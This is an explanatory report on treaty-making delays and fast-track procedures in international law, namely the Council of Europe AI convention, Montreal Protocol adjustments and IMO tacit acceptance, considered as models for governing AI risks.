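# Fast-Track Mechanisms in International Law and Their Fit for AI Risks

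## Where the time goes when states make or change a treaty

A fast-track mechanism in international law is a procedure that lets states make, change or begin to apply a binding rule without completing every step of ordinary treaty-making. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. There is no world parliament, so states are generally bound only by rules they have agreed to. Most of the delay comes from each government having to agree separately, on its own calendar and often with its parliament's permission.

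The useful measure is lead time, the time from when a problem is recognized to when states are bound by a rule about it and carry it out. It can be long even for technical legal matters. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for treaties themselves. A UN commission of lawyers spent years on a draft, then delegates met in Vienna for two sessions totaling about fifteen weeks and adopted the text on 22 May 1969. It entered into force on 27 January 1980, ten years and eight months later.

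When a technology changes quickly, a delay like that may leave a rule out of date by the time it takes effect. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a Global Public Policy Institute study (Hoxtell, 2025), describes AI as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, or pacing problem. Regulators who act early have to guess at a technology's effects, but if they wait until the effects are clear, habits and investments built around it are already hard to change.

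The only binding international treaty on AI so far is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It makes a good example because its dates are well documented. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements.

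### Agreeing to negotiate

Before drafting starts, enough governments have to agree that a problem calls for a treaty rather than a declaration, a code of conduct or no action. They also have to pick a forum. Any government whose participation the others think essential can delay this stage just by not being ready.

In July 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, named AI a priority. That September the organisation set up an ad hoc committee (CAHAI) to find out whether a legal framework was feasible. In its feasibility study of December 2020, CAHAI argued for a new binding treaty over a non-binding text or an update of existing treaties. A consultation with more than 200 participants followed in May 2021. According to Hoxtell, the binding option had broad support, though some companies and technical groups feared that rigid rules would fall behind the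 technology. In December 2021 CAHAI delivered a paper on the possible elements of a treaty, and its mandate expired.

So 27 months passed before the actual negotiation could begin. That time was not obviously wasted, because the elements paper provided the structure for the final text, but no government had yet had to make a concession.

### Bargaining and adoption

A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 with instructions to write the treaty. All 46 Council of Europe member states could vote. The European Union and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part without a vote. There were also 68 observers from civil society and industry, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

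Political influence mattered more than votes. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, and each had a reason for caution at home. The EU was still negotiating its own AI Act, and people Hoxtell interviewed recalled that Commission officials deliberately slowed the treaty talks until EU governments gave them a formal mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. The American negotiators had no federal AI law to rely on and did not want to get ahead of Congress. They pushed for general principles and for duties on public bodies only.

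Several EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, also preferred a modest text that many states would join to a demanding one that few would. They could easily accept a weaker treaty because the AI Act would bind their companies either way. Campaigning groups such as Access Now warned that the result would be closer to a declaration of principles. The committee finished a second reading in December 2023, but governments could still scrutinize every provision of the draft published that month (Council of Europe, 2023). The third and last reading ended on 14 March 2024, according to *Council of Europe committee draws up AI agreement with “global reach”* (The Swiss Times, 2024).

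The next step is adoption, when negotiators or a treaty body fix the text of a rule, though this does not bind anyone to it. The Committee of Ministers adopted the AI convention on 17 May 2024.

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) commits each party to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. It lists principles such as transparency, accountability and respect for privacy. Parties must also assess risks and give people seriously affected by an AI system a way to complain. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party declares how it will deal with the risks, and the declarations so far differ a good deal. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

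The exclusions matter more for advanced AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would therefore mostly not apply to a company training a powerful model that it has not released. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, ties the treaty's scope to the forum that produced it. This is some evidence that the choice of forum, made years before the bargaining, had already settled part of the outcome.

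The Council of Europe presents this generality as a strength. Its brochure describes the treaty as technology-neutral, so that it can "stand the test of time". Leaving out technical limits does avoid the problem of updating them, but it would not work for a rule that needs a number, such as a compute threshold (an amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a rule applies).

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

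The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and ten signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed that day. Signing a treaty usually does not make a state a party to it, though newspapers often treat it that way. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, explains that where a treaty requires ratification, a signature does not establish consent to be bound, the formal act by which a state takes on a treaty's obligations. A signatory's only duty is to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Even signing can need domestic approval. Moldova signed after a parliamentary committee had endorsed the treaty, according to IPN's *Moldova to sign CoE Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

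A state normally ratifies a treaty to give its formal consent to be bound by it, often after a vote in its parliament. Some states call the same act acceptance or approval. A state that did not sign can sometimes join later by accession, which has the same legal effect. In each case, the state sends a document to the depositary, the office that keeps the original treaty and notifies everyone of who has joined and when. The depositary for the AI convention is the Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

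When a state signs or ratifies a treaty, it may try to attach a reservation, a statement excluding or modifying a provision as applied to itself. Reservations let a reluctant government join at once, but they make obligations less uniform across parties. The AI convention permits only one, for federal states whose central government cannot direct their provinces or cantons. A government that objects to any other article must accept it or stay out.

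The EU took 20 months to ratify the treaty after signing it, even though it was about as well placed to ratify as anyone, since it already had the AI Act to carry out the treaty with. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025) dates the Commission's proposal that the EU conclude the treaty to 3 June 2025, nine months after signing. The European Parliament consented nine months later, on 11 March 2026. Its procedure file, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, records 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, which suggests no great controversy. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026.

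Switzerland is slower because its government wants to make the necessary changes to Swiss law before ratifying. It decided to ratify in February 2025, before it had signed, and planned to put a draft law out for consultation by the end of 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) now gives spring 2027, and consultation is an early step in Swiss lawmaking. Ukraine signed in May 2025 but still needs a vote in its parliament, according to the Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025). In the United States, a treaty that goes to the Senate needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present.

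A treaty legally binds the states that consented to it from the date it enters into force, and its own text sets the conditions for that. This treaty requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed.

By late 2026 the treaty was far from entering into force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, and none of them has ratified. If four more ratifications, including at least three by member states, arrived in mid-December 2026, the treaty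 would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

| Stage of the AI convention | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to negotiate | September 2019 to December 2021 | 27 |
| Bargaining, in earnest only from spring 2023 | January 2022 to March 2024 | 26 |
| From finished text to adoption | March to May 2024 | 2 |
| From adoption to opening for signature | May to September 2024 | 4 |
| Waiting for five ratifications | September 2024 to December 2026 | 27, and still running |

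States that took no part in the drafting, including China, cannot join until the treaty is in force, and then only by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties. The wait also delays the conference of the parties, the meeting where all the states bound by a treaty review how it is working and discuss changes to it.

### National law and later amendment

Even a ratified treaty changes little until ministries, regulators and courts act on it. Each party to the AI convention must have an independent body to oversee compliance and must report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining. How long the rest takes depends on what a state has to change. Parties are to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, and according to the explanatory report, existing law may be enough. A government that considers its current laws adequate could therefore implement much of the convention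 without passing new ones. Switzerland, by contrast, does its implementation work before ratifying, which adds to the wait for entry into force.

As circumstances change, states may need to amend a treaty, which means changing its text. An amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, so it can send the treaty back through bargaining, adoption and ratification. Under Article 28 of the AI convention, a party, the Committee of Ministers or the conference of the parties may propose an amendment. The conference gives its opinion on proposals from the other two, and the Committee of Ministers approves the text. The amendment enters into force thirty days after all parties have notified their acceptance. Lawyers call this explicit acceptance, meaning that a change takes effect only after enough states have declared that they accept it.

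The drafters chose this rule so that all parties would have an equal say and be bound by the same version of the treaty as it changed. But the rule lets a parliament block a change for everybody by never voting on it, and each new party adds another parliament that can do this. The drafters meant the procedure for fairly minor procedural and technical changes. They expected major changes to come as separate amending protocols, which need their own negotiations.

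The conference of the parties offers only a partial way around these delays. It can make recommendations on how to interpret the treaty, which parties should take into account in good faith but which are not binding. It has no fixed schedule, though a majority of parties can call for a meeting. The Council of Europe's record does not suggest that it revises treaties quickly. Its data protection convention opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force in 1985, but the Council did not adopt a protocol to modernise it until 2018.

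### The shortcuts, and which stage each one cuts

States have found ways to shorten or skip several of these stages:

- **Adjustments** under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, tighten existing limits for all parties and skip ratification of the change.
- **Tacit acceptance**, common in shipping treaties, puts an adopted amendment into effect on a set date unless enough states object. It replaces the open-ended wait for acceptances.
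- **Opt-outs** work in a similar way for the health regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO): a state that does not refuse a new rule within a deadline is bound, so nobody waits for its ratification.
- **A public health emergency of international concern** is the formal alarm that the WHO's Director-General can declare under those regulations. It needs no new negotiation because states granted the power in advance.
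- **Provisional application** is an agreement to carry out a treaty, or part of it, before it has entered into force. It cuts the wait for other states to ratify.
- **Protocols** are further treaties under a framework convention that set detailed duties. Leaving the details to them shortens the first round of bargaining, though the details still need a round of their own.
- **Treaties made soon after a disaster** can shorten the stages at the very start, because governments that saw no urgency before the event now want a text.

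Most of these devices apply after states have agreed on a rule or on who may make it, which limits how much they could have sped up the AI convention. Provisional application might have brought the treaty into use in 2024 among willing governments, but it would not have shortened the 56 months between the first committee and the adopted text.

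## The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

Under the AI convention, one parliament can hold up an amendment for every party by not voting on it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol avoid this for a large class of changes. They can agree at a meeting to tighten the treaty's limits, and some months later the new limits bind every party, including those whose parliaments have not considered them.

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, were depleting it. The *Ozone Timeline* from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, dates the Protocol's adoption to 16 September 1987 and its entry into force to 1 January 1989, more than fourteen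 years after that warning. The first limits were modest: developed countries had to freeze their CFC use, cut it by a fifth from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. All stricter limits came later, by amendment or adjustment.

### From expert report to binding limit

Paragraph 9 of Article 2 sets out the adjustment procedure, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* gives the current wording. Article 6 requires the parties to review their control measures at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists, engineers and economists, and any adjustment must be based on one of these assessments. The first panels reported in 1989, the year the Protocol took effect, and the parties adopted the first adjustments in June 1990.

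The Secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. At the meeting the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they may vote "as a last resort". The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, then notifies every government of the decision, which enters into force six months after the notice unless the parties have chosen another date.

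Article 2(9) makes adjustments "binding on all Parties". It contains no right to object, and the Protocol does not allow reservations. A government that cannot accept an adjustment can escape it only by withdrawing from the whole treaty. It can withdraw only after being bound for four years, and the withdrawal takes another year to take effect.

The 1995 round shows the procedure's normal pace. The parties adopted a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December. The UN sent its notice on 5 February 1996, and the changes took effect on 5 August, according to the notice reproduced in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). Those eight months, plus the six months for which a proposal must circulate before adoption, make about fourteen months from proposal to binding rule. Under these terms the process could hardly take less than a year, not counting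 the scientific assessment.

### Who can outvote whom

The voting rule has changed once. Under the original 1987 text, preserved in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few industrial economies used most of the world's CFCs, so the second condition let them block any adjustment. Developing countries, whose consumption was small, could have been outvoted on limits that would shape their later growth.

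The parties replaced that condition in 1990. The London Amendment, contained in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), requires the two-thirds to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. For this purpose, a developing country is one that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person. The treaty gives these countries later deadlines, and they now make up roughly 150 of the 198 parties. If every party voted, they could reach two-thirds on their own, but they would still need more than half of the other 50 or so. Either group can therefore block an adjustment, but no single state can.

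The parties have never voted on an adjustment, or on anything else. They came close in 2026, when the Eastern European states could not agree on a candidate for the committee that reviews compliance, and Russia and Czechia both put themselves forward. The Ozone Secretariat's *OEWG48* (2026) described a vote as "unprecedented in the 40 year history of the Montreal Protocol". In July the Eastern European states settled on Azerbaijan instead, and an extraordinary meeting approved the committee's members by acclamation, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported.

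The public record of agreed texts does not show how much the voting rule mattered. It may have mattered a good deal, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain for a concession instead of refusing outright. Or the parties may have made adjustments only where nobody felt strongly enough to hold out. Either way, the parties have never tested whether they would hold an unwilling major power to a limit it had voted against.

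### What an adjustment can change

An adjustment revises numbers already in the treaty (in an AI agreement, the nearest equivalent would be a compute threshold). The parties can use it to change how much of a listed chemical a country may produce or consume, and by when. They can also correct the ozone-depleting potentials, which compare the damage done by a kilogram of each chemical with that done by a kilogram of a standard CFC. These values determine how much the chemical counts against a country's limit.

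In 1995 the parties lowered one cap on HCFCs, milder substitutes for CFCs, by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight". They lowered the ozone-depleting potential assigned to methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6. They also set later deadlines for developing countries, so the parties can use the procedure to allow more time as well as to tighten limits. In 2018 they used it to loosen a rule slightly, allowing a few narrow uses of HCFCs, such as servicing existing fire-fighting equipment, to continue after 2020.

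Adding new chemicals or new kinds of duty to the Protocol requires an amendment. In 1999 the parties had to amend it to add a single substance, bromochloromethane. They also needed amendments to create a fund, to require licences for trade in controlled chemicals, and to change the voting rule. The 1987 text was a little ambiguous about new substances. It sent decisions on them through the ordinary amendment procedure, but also provided that such a decision became effective once two-thirds of the parties voting accepted it. The London Amendment deleted the two-thirds provision.

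Adjustments also depend on earlier amendments. Although they bind "all Parties", they cannot change the limits on a chemical for a state that never accepted any. The procedure therefore works best on the oldest controls, which every party accepted on joining.

### The record

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings and amendments at five. The adoption dates are in the consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), and the last column below gives the number of months from adoption to entry into force.

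| Adopted | Type | Main change | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 29 June 1990 | Adjustment | CFCs and halons (fire-fighting gases) to end by 2000 | 7 March 1991 | 8 |
| London, 29 June 1990 | Amendment | Adds ten more CFCs and two solvents; creates the Multilateral Fund | 10 August 1992 | 25 |
| Copenhagen, 25 November 1992 | Adjustment | Halons to end by 1994, CFCs by 1996 | 22 September 1993 | 10 |
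| Copenhagen, 25 November 1992 | Amendment | Adds HCFCs, HBFCs and methyl bromide | 14 June 1994 | 19 |
| Vienna, 7 December 1995 | Adjustment | Methyl bromide to end by 2010; HCFC dates for developing countries | 5 August 1996 (methyl bromide: 1 January 1997) | 8 |
| Montreal, 17 September 1997 | Adjustment | Methyl bromide to end by 2005 | 5 June 1998 | 9 |
| Montreal, 17 September 1997 | Amendment | Requires licences for imports and exports | 10 November 1999 | 26 |
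| Beijing, 3 December 1999 | Adjustment | Phases out extra production for developing countries' needs | 28 July 2000 | 8 |
| Beijing, 3 December 1999 | Amendment | Adds bromochloromethane; limits HCFC production | 25 February 2002 | 27 |
| Montreal, 21 September 2007 | Adjustment | HCFCs to end ten years earlier | 14 May 2008 | 8 |
| Kigali, 15 October 2016 | Amendment | Adds HFCs | 1 January 2019 | 27 |
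| Quito, 9 November 2018 | Adjustment | Allows a few narrow uses of HCFCs after 2020 | 21 June 2019 | 7 |

The phase-out dates in the table are those for developed countries, which faced the earlier deadlines.

The most impressive adjustments were to the limits on CFCs. Under the 1987 text, developed countries could have kept using half their 1986 amount indefinitely. At London in 1990, the parties moved the halving forward to 1995 and set an end date of 2000 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Two and a half years later, at Copenhagen, they ordered a 75 per cent cut from January 1994, only thirteen months away, and an end to production and consumption from January 1996, except for agreed essential uses and some supply to developing countries.

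Adjustments adopted on the same day as the London Amendment set the 2000 deadline for the CFCs in the original treaty. Popular accounts tend to credit the amendments instead. The US Environmental Protection Agency's archived page *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, for example, attributes the deadline for CFCs to the London Amendment.

Each amendment needed only 20 ratifications to enter into force and took 19 to 27 months to do so, which is not very long by treaty standards, but it then bound only the states that had ratified it. By the end of July 1993, three years after the London Amendment was adopted, only 65 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The Copenhagen adjustments, adopted less than a year earlier, were about to bind every party to the Protocol.

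The remaining states took many years to ratify. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists each ratification of the London Amendment in *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. About 140 states had ratified after ten years, and the total passed 90 per cent of today's 197 only in 2005. Apart from South Sudan, which did not exist until 2011, the last to join was Angola, 21 years after adoption. By late 2008, when the Protocol had 193 parties, 184 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, 167 the Montreal Amendment and 144 the Beijing Amendment. All four amendments reached universal ratification in 2014.

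### Kigali, where an adjustment was not available

Manufacturers replaced the chemicals the Protocol was phasing out with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are greenhouse gases, some of them thousands of times more powerful than carbon dioxide. HFCs were not on the treaty's lists, so the parties could add them only by amendment.

The Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate. The talks ended in Kigali on 15 October 2016, as the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) recounts. HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year at the time. Had it grown that fast throughout the talks, it would have reached between 1.9 and 2.7 times its starting level. Much of the delay came from disputes over who should cut first and who would pay, which no rule on entry into force can shorten.

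The Kigali Amendment reached its threshold of 20 ratifications more than a year before 1 January 2019, the earliest date its text allowed for entry into force. It did not yet bind the largest producers, since China and India ratified in 2021 and the United States in 2022. By November 2026, 176 of 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), and the 22 that had not included Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. Kigali is well ahead of the London Amendment at the same age, but after ten years one party in nine is still not bound by it, a gap that never arises with an adjustment to an established control.

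Trade bans give states an incentive to accept the controls on a chemical. Under a clause the parties added in 1990, a state that has not accepted those controls counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical, even if it has joined the Protocol. The other parties must stop trading the chemical with it. For HFCs, this ban starts in 2033. Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can also tighten the limits on them by adjustment and update the figures for each gas's warming effect the same way. They have not yet done either.

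### Compliance, and what the reports missed

Parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat's account of the November 2026 meeting in Kigali. Nearly all have met their first HFC targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Each government must report its production, imports and exports every year, and in most recent years all but a few have done so.

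A government that misses a target deals first with the Implementation Committee, which has ten members from five regional groups. The parties set up this non-compliance procedure on an interim basis in 1990 and made it permanent in 1992. A state can also report itself under the procedure. The committee usually agrees on a timetable with the government and recommends help. The parties can go further and issue a caution, or suspend a state's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in controlled chemicals with other parties.

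In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it and several of its neighbours would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. An adjustment agreed at the Copenhagen meeting had brought that deadline forward by four years while their economies were collapsing. The parties kept Russia in the treaty under supervision, and donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000, about when the older London timetable would have required it. The adjustment was legally binding on Russia, but it probably did little to speed up its phase-out.

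The compliance system also relies on the Multilateral Fund, which the London Amendment created. Through it, richer parties pay the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur in meeting their limits. The amendment also states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this support. If a developing country notifies the Secretariat that it cannot meet a limit because the support has fallen short, the parties must consider the case at their next meeting and may not use the non-compliance procedure against it in the meantime.

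The Fund began work in 1991, and the parties refill it every three years. The last round came to nearly $1 billion. The parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, only $360 million of it new money. The treaty's experts had estimated a need of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, but a significant part of the last round was unspent, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks.

The reporting system did not detect the worst known breach. Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, even though governments were reporting almost no production. They inferred this because the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. A year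 later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. The system eventually worked, but new production had gone on for about six years before scientists published evidence of it, using measurements that did not depend on government reports. The sources of the rest of the increase remain unclear.

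A similar discrepancy remains unresolved for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making other chemicals. Measured emissions exceed reported and estimated ones by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). At the 2026 meeting the parties only encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

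### What a US court made of the parties' later decisions

An adjustment binds a state under international law, but that does not make it enforceable in the state's own courts. The leading US case is *NRDC v. EPA*, a dispute over the fumigant methyl bromide that a federal appeals court in Washington decided in August 2006. The 1997 adjustments required developed countries to stop using methyl bromide by 2005, except for critical uses that the parties agreed to. In 2004 the parties approved a quantity for American growers and attached conditions, including that the country should take its existing stocks into account. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency, arguing that the agency's rule allowed too much new production.

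The judges ruled against the group, holding that the parties' decisions were political commitments between governments and not law that an American court could enforce. In their view, a different answer would have raised a serious constitutional problem, because foreign governments would be making American law without a vote in Congress or the Senate's consent to a new treaty.

The case did not involve the 1997 adjustment itself, and an adjustment is on firmer ground than the decisions the group relied on. Article 2(9) expressly makes adjustments binding, and the Senate had approved that article when it approved the treaty. Congress had also dealt with the problem in advance. The Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, directs the agency to speed up its own phase-out schedule when the parties adopt a faster one. An adjustment therefore reaches American companies through an ordinary domestic rule,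 under a statute that anticipates it, and the time the agency needs to write that rule belongs in the lead time. (A US-supplied copy of *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) carries the label "not in force for the United States". Nothing in Article 2(9) allows for that, and it may be a cataloguing error.)

A treaty on another subject would lack such a statute unless its parties' legislatures passed one, and the ruling gives American negotiators a reason to ask for one first.

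### How much credit the procedure deserves

Critics of treating the Montreal Protocol as a model usually object, with good reason, that ozone was an easy problem. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so a government enforcing a limit had few factories to inspect. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the total, announced in 1988 that it would stop, and a company with patents on the replacements could expect to gain from a ban.

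Funding also mattered, perhaps more than the voting rules. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, both only after the parties had agreed on the Fund. Had they stayed out, adjustments would not have bound the countries where CFC use had the most room to grow.

The argument from substitutes is weaker than it sounds, because the tightening helped produce some of the substitutes that people now use to explain it. In 1987 no replacement was obviously ready for many uses, and industry expected any that emerged to be expensive, so companies resisted limits. Some of the substitutes available by the mid-1990s existed because the deadlines had made them worth developing.

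The parties often adopt adjustments and amendments at the same meeting, and comparing the two partly isolates the effect of the procedure. At Montreal in 1997, the same delegates agreed to both on the same day, with the same companies and the same Fund involved. The adjustments bound every party in nine months. The amendment took 26 months to bind its first 20 or so parties and 17 years to bind them all. The comparison is imperfect because a licensing system is harder for a government to adopt than a new date, and some states probably behaved as if bound before they ratified. But the gap is too wide for these factors to explain all of it.

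If the parties had put the Copenhagen CFC cuts into the amendment they adopted the same day, the cuts would have entered into force on 14 June 1994, more than five months after the first deadline, and only for a minority of the parties.

The procedure did not make the parties willing to act, though. Article 2(9) has barely changed since 1992, but the parties adjusted the treaty five times in the 1990s and only twice since, the second time to relax a rule. This is partly because the treaty's success left less to tighten. The parties could still tighten HFC limits a lot, but they have not used their power to do so since gaining it in 2019.

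## Shipping rules that take effect unless enough states object

A government can avoid a Montreal adjustment only by withdrawing from the protocol, but shipping treaties let governments object instead. After a committee adopts a technical change, each government has a set time to object, and the change then binds every government that stayed silent. Shipping has relied on this procedure, called tacit acceptance, for more than fifty years.

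The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates international shipping, is responsible for more than 50 treaties. Two are most relevant here. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) covers how owners build, equip and operate ships. The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) covers what ships may release into the sea and the air.

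### Why explicit acceptance failed

Under IMO's early conventions, amendments needed explicit acceptance, usually by two-thirds of the parties. According to IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to how its treaties work, amending a convention therefore normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force.

The 1960 version of SOLAS entered into force in 1965. Governments adopted amendments to it in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 governments instead wrote a new convention that included all six sets. That convention also needed ratifications and entered into force only in 1980, so a safety rule that delegates agreed in 1966 took about fourteen years to become binding.

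Governments probably did not oppose these amendments, since they later put them into the new convention. More likely, few ministries or parliaments got round to approving a change in ship equipment, and under explicit acceptance that had the same effect as a refusal. Drafters reversed the effect of inaction by putting tacit acceptance into the 1972 convention on preventing collisions, MARPOL in 1973 and the new SOLAS in 1974.

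### The steps under SOLAS and MARPOL

South Africa reproduces the SOLAS amendment article in its *Merchant Shipping Act* (1951) and the MARPOL one in its *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986). Both treaties keep their technical rules in annexes and have nearly the same procedure for amending an annex.

| Step | SOLAS | MARPOL |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation of the proposal | At least 6 months before the committee considers it | At least 6 months before the committee considers it |
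| Adoption by committee vote | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting, with at least a third of all parties in the room | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting |
| Time to object | 2 years, or a different period of at least 1 year if two-thirds agree | At least 10 months |
| Objections that block the change | More than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage | At least a third of the parties, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage |
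| Entry into force | 6 months after the objection period ends | 6 months after the objection period ends |
| Shortest time from adoption | 18 months | 16 months |

Including the six months of circulation, a proposal takes at least two years to become binding under SOLAS and at least 22 months under MARPOL. That is slower than a Montreal adjustment and not much quicker than the Montreal Protocol's ordinary amendments. Tacit acceptance does provide broader coverage than those amendments, because a SOLAS amendment, once it enters into force, binds every party that has not objected.

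The tonnage condition protects the states whose ships would have to follow the rule. Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the state where its owner registered it, and that flag state is responsible for the ship's condition. A few states have very large registers, so a small group could block an amendment that every other state wanted.

One government's objection exempts it from an amendment without blocking the amendment for others, much as a refusal does under the WHO's health regulations. Under SOLAS, a government can also exempt itself for up to a year without objecting. Under MARPOL, it can declare that an amendment to an annex will not bind it until it expressly approves the amendment.

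If a state objects to an amendment under SOLAS, other parties may refuse to recognise its ships' certificates on that subject. A ship with doubtful papers can lose days in port, which probably helps explain why amendments pass so easily. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To Annex I To The International Convention*, for example, records a set of MARPOL changes that entered into force on 4 April 1993 without any objections.

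Two-thirds of the parties must still explicitly accept any change to the articles of either treaty or to the first chapter of the SOLAS annex, and any new MARPOL annex. MARPOL also lets the committee require explicit acceptance of an amendment to an existing annex when it adopts that amendment. The United States tried to use this provision in October 2025.

### The port and ship security code

The security rules adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 show how fast the procedure can go when governments are in a hurry. IMO's Assembly, the meeting of all its members, ordered an urgent review on 20 November 2001. A committee and a working group then drafted the rules for just over a year, according to Steamship Mutual's *IMO Adopts Comprehensive Maritime Security Measures* (2010). In December 2002, 108 SOLAS governments met in London for a week and, on 12 December, adopted the International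 Ship and Port Facility Security Code and the SOLAS amendments that made it binding.

Under IMO's *Conference resolution 1 and related amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2002), the amendments would count as accepted on 1 January 2004 unless enough governments objected, and would enter into force six months later.

| Stage of the security code | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From the attacks to the order for a review | 11 September to 20 November 2001 | 2 |
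| Drafting and adoption | 20 November 2001 to 12 December 2002 | 13 |
| Time to object | 12 December 2002 to 1 January 2004 | 13 |
| Wait before entry into force | 1 January to 1 July 2004 | 6 |

The whole process took 34 months, more than half of which were waiting periods that SOLAS requires even in an emergency. The conference set the objection period less than three weeks longer than the one-year minimum, so the process could hardly have moved faster after adoption.

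Governments and ports needed that time, and for many it was too short. The code requires ships and ports to have government-approved security plans, trained security officers and certain equipment. In late May 2004 the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) cited an IMO survey in which about 9 per cent of 20,722 ships and 5.4 per cent of 5,578 ports had approved security measures.

By 1 July, governments had reported approved plans for more than 86 per cent of ships and 69 per cent of port facilities, according to MarineLink (2004). They had issued only 56 per cent of the ship certificates, which IMO's Secretary-General blamed on administrative bottlenecks. By December, about 90 per cent of ships had certificates, and 89.5 per cent of more than 9,000 declared port facilities had approved plans, according to RSIS (2004), a school of international studies in Singapore. These figures are mostly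 governments' own counts of paperwork, and an approved plan does not prove that security measures are in place. Still, reported compliance rose sharply within a few months.

Part of the reason is that the conference allowed no extensions and gave ports the power to inspect, delay, detain or turn away ships that fall short of the requirements. Ports were under pressure too, since IMO warned before the deadline that a compliant ship could endanger its own security status by calling at a port without an approved plan.

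Governments can also respond to events without amending the code. They set one of three security levels for their ships and ports, for normal, medium and high threat, and each level triggers measures already written into the plans. The code has a binding part, which governments can amend by tacit acceptance, and a guidance part, which a committee can change by an ordinary decision.

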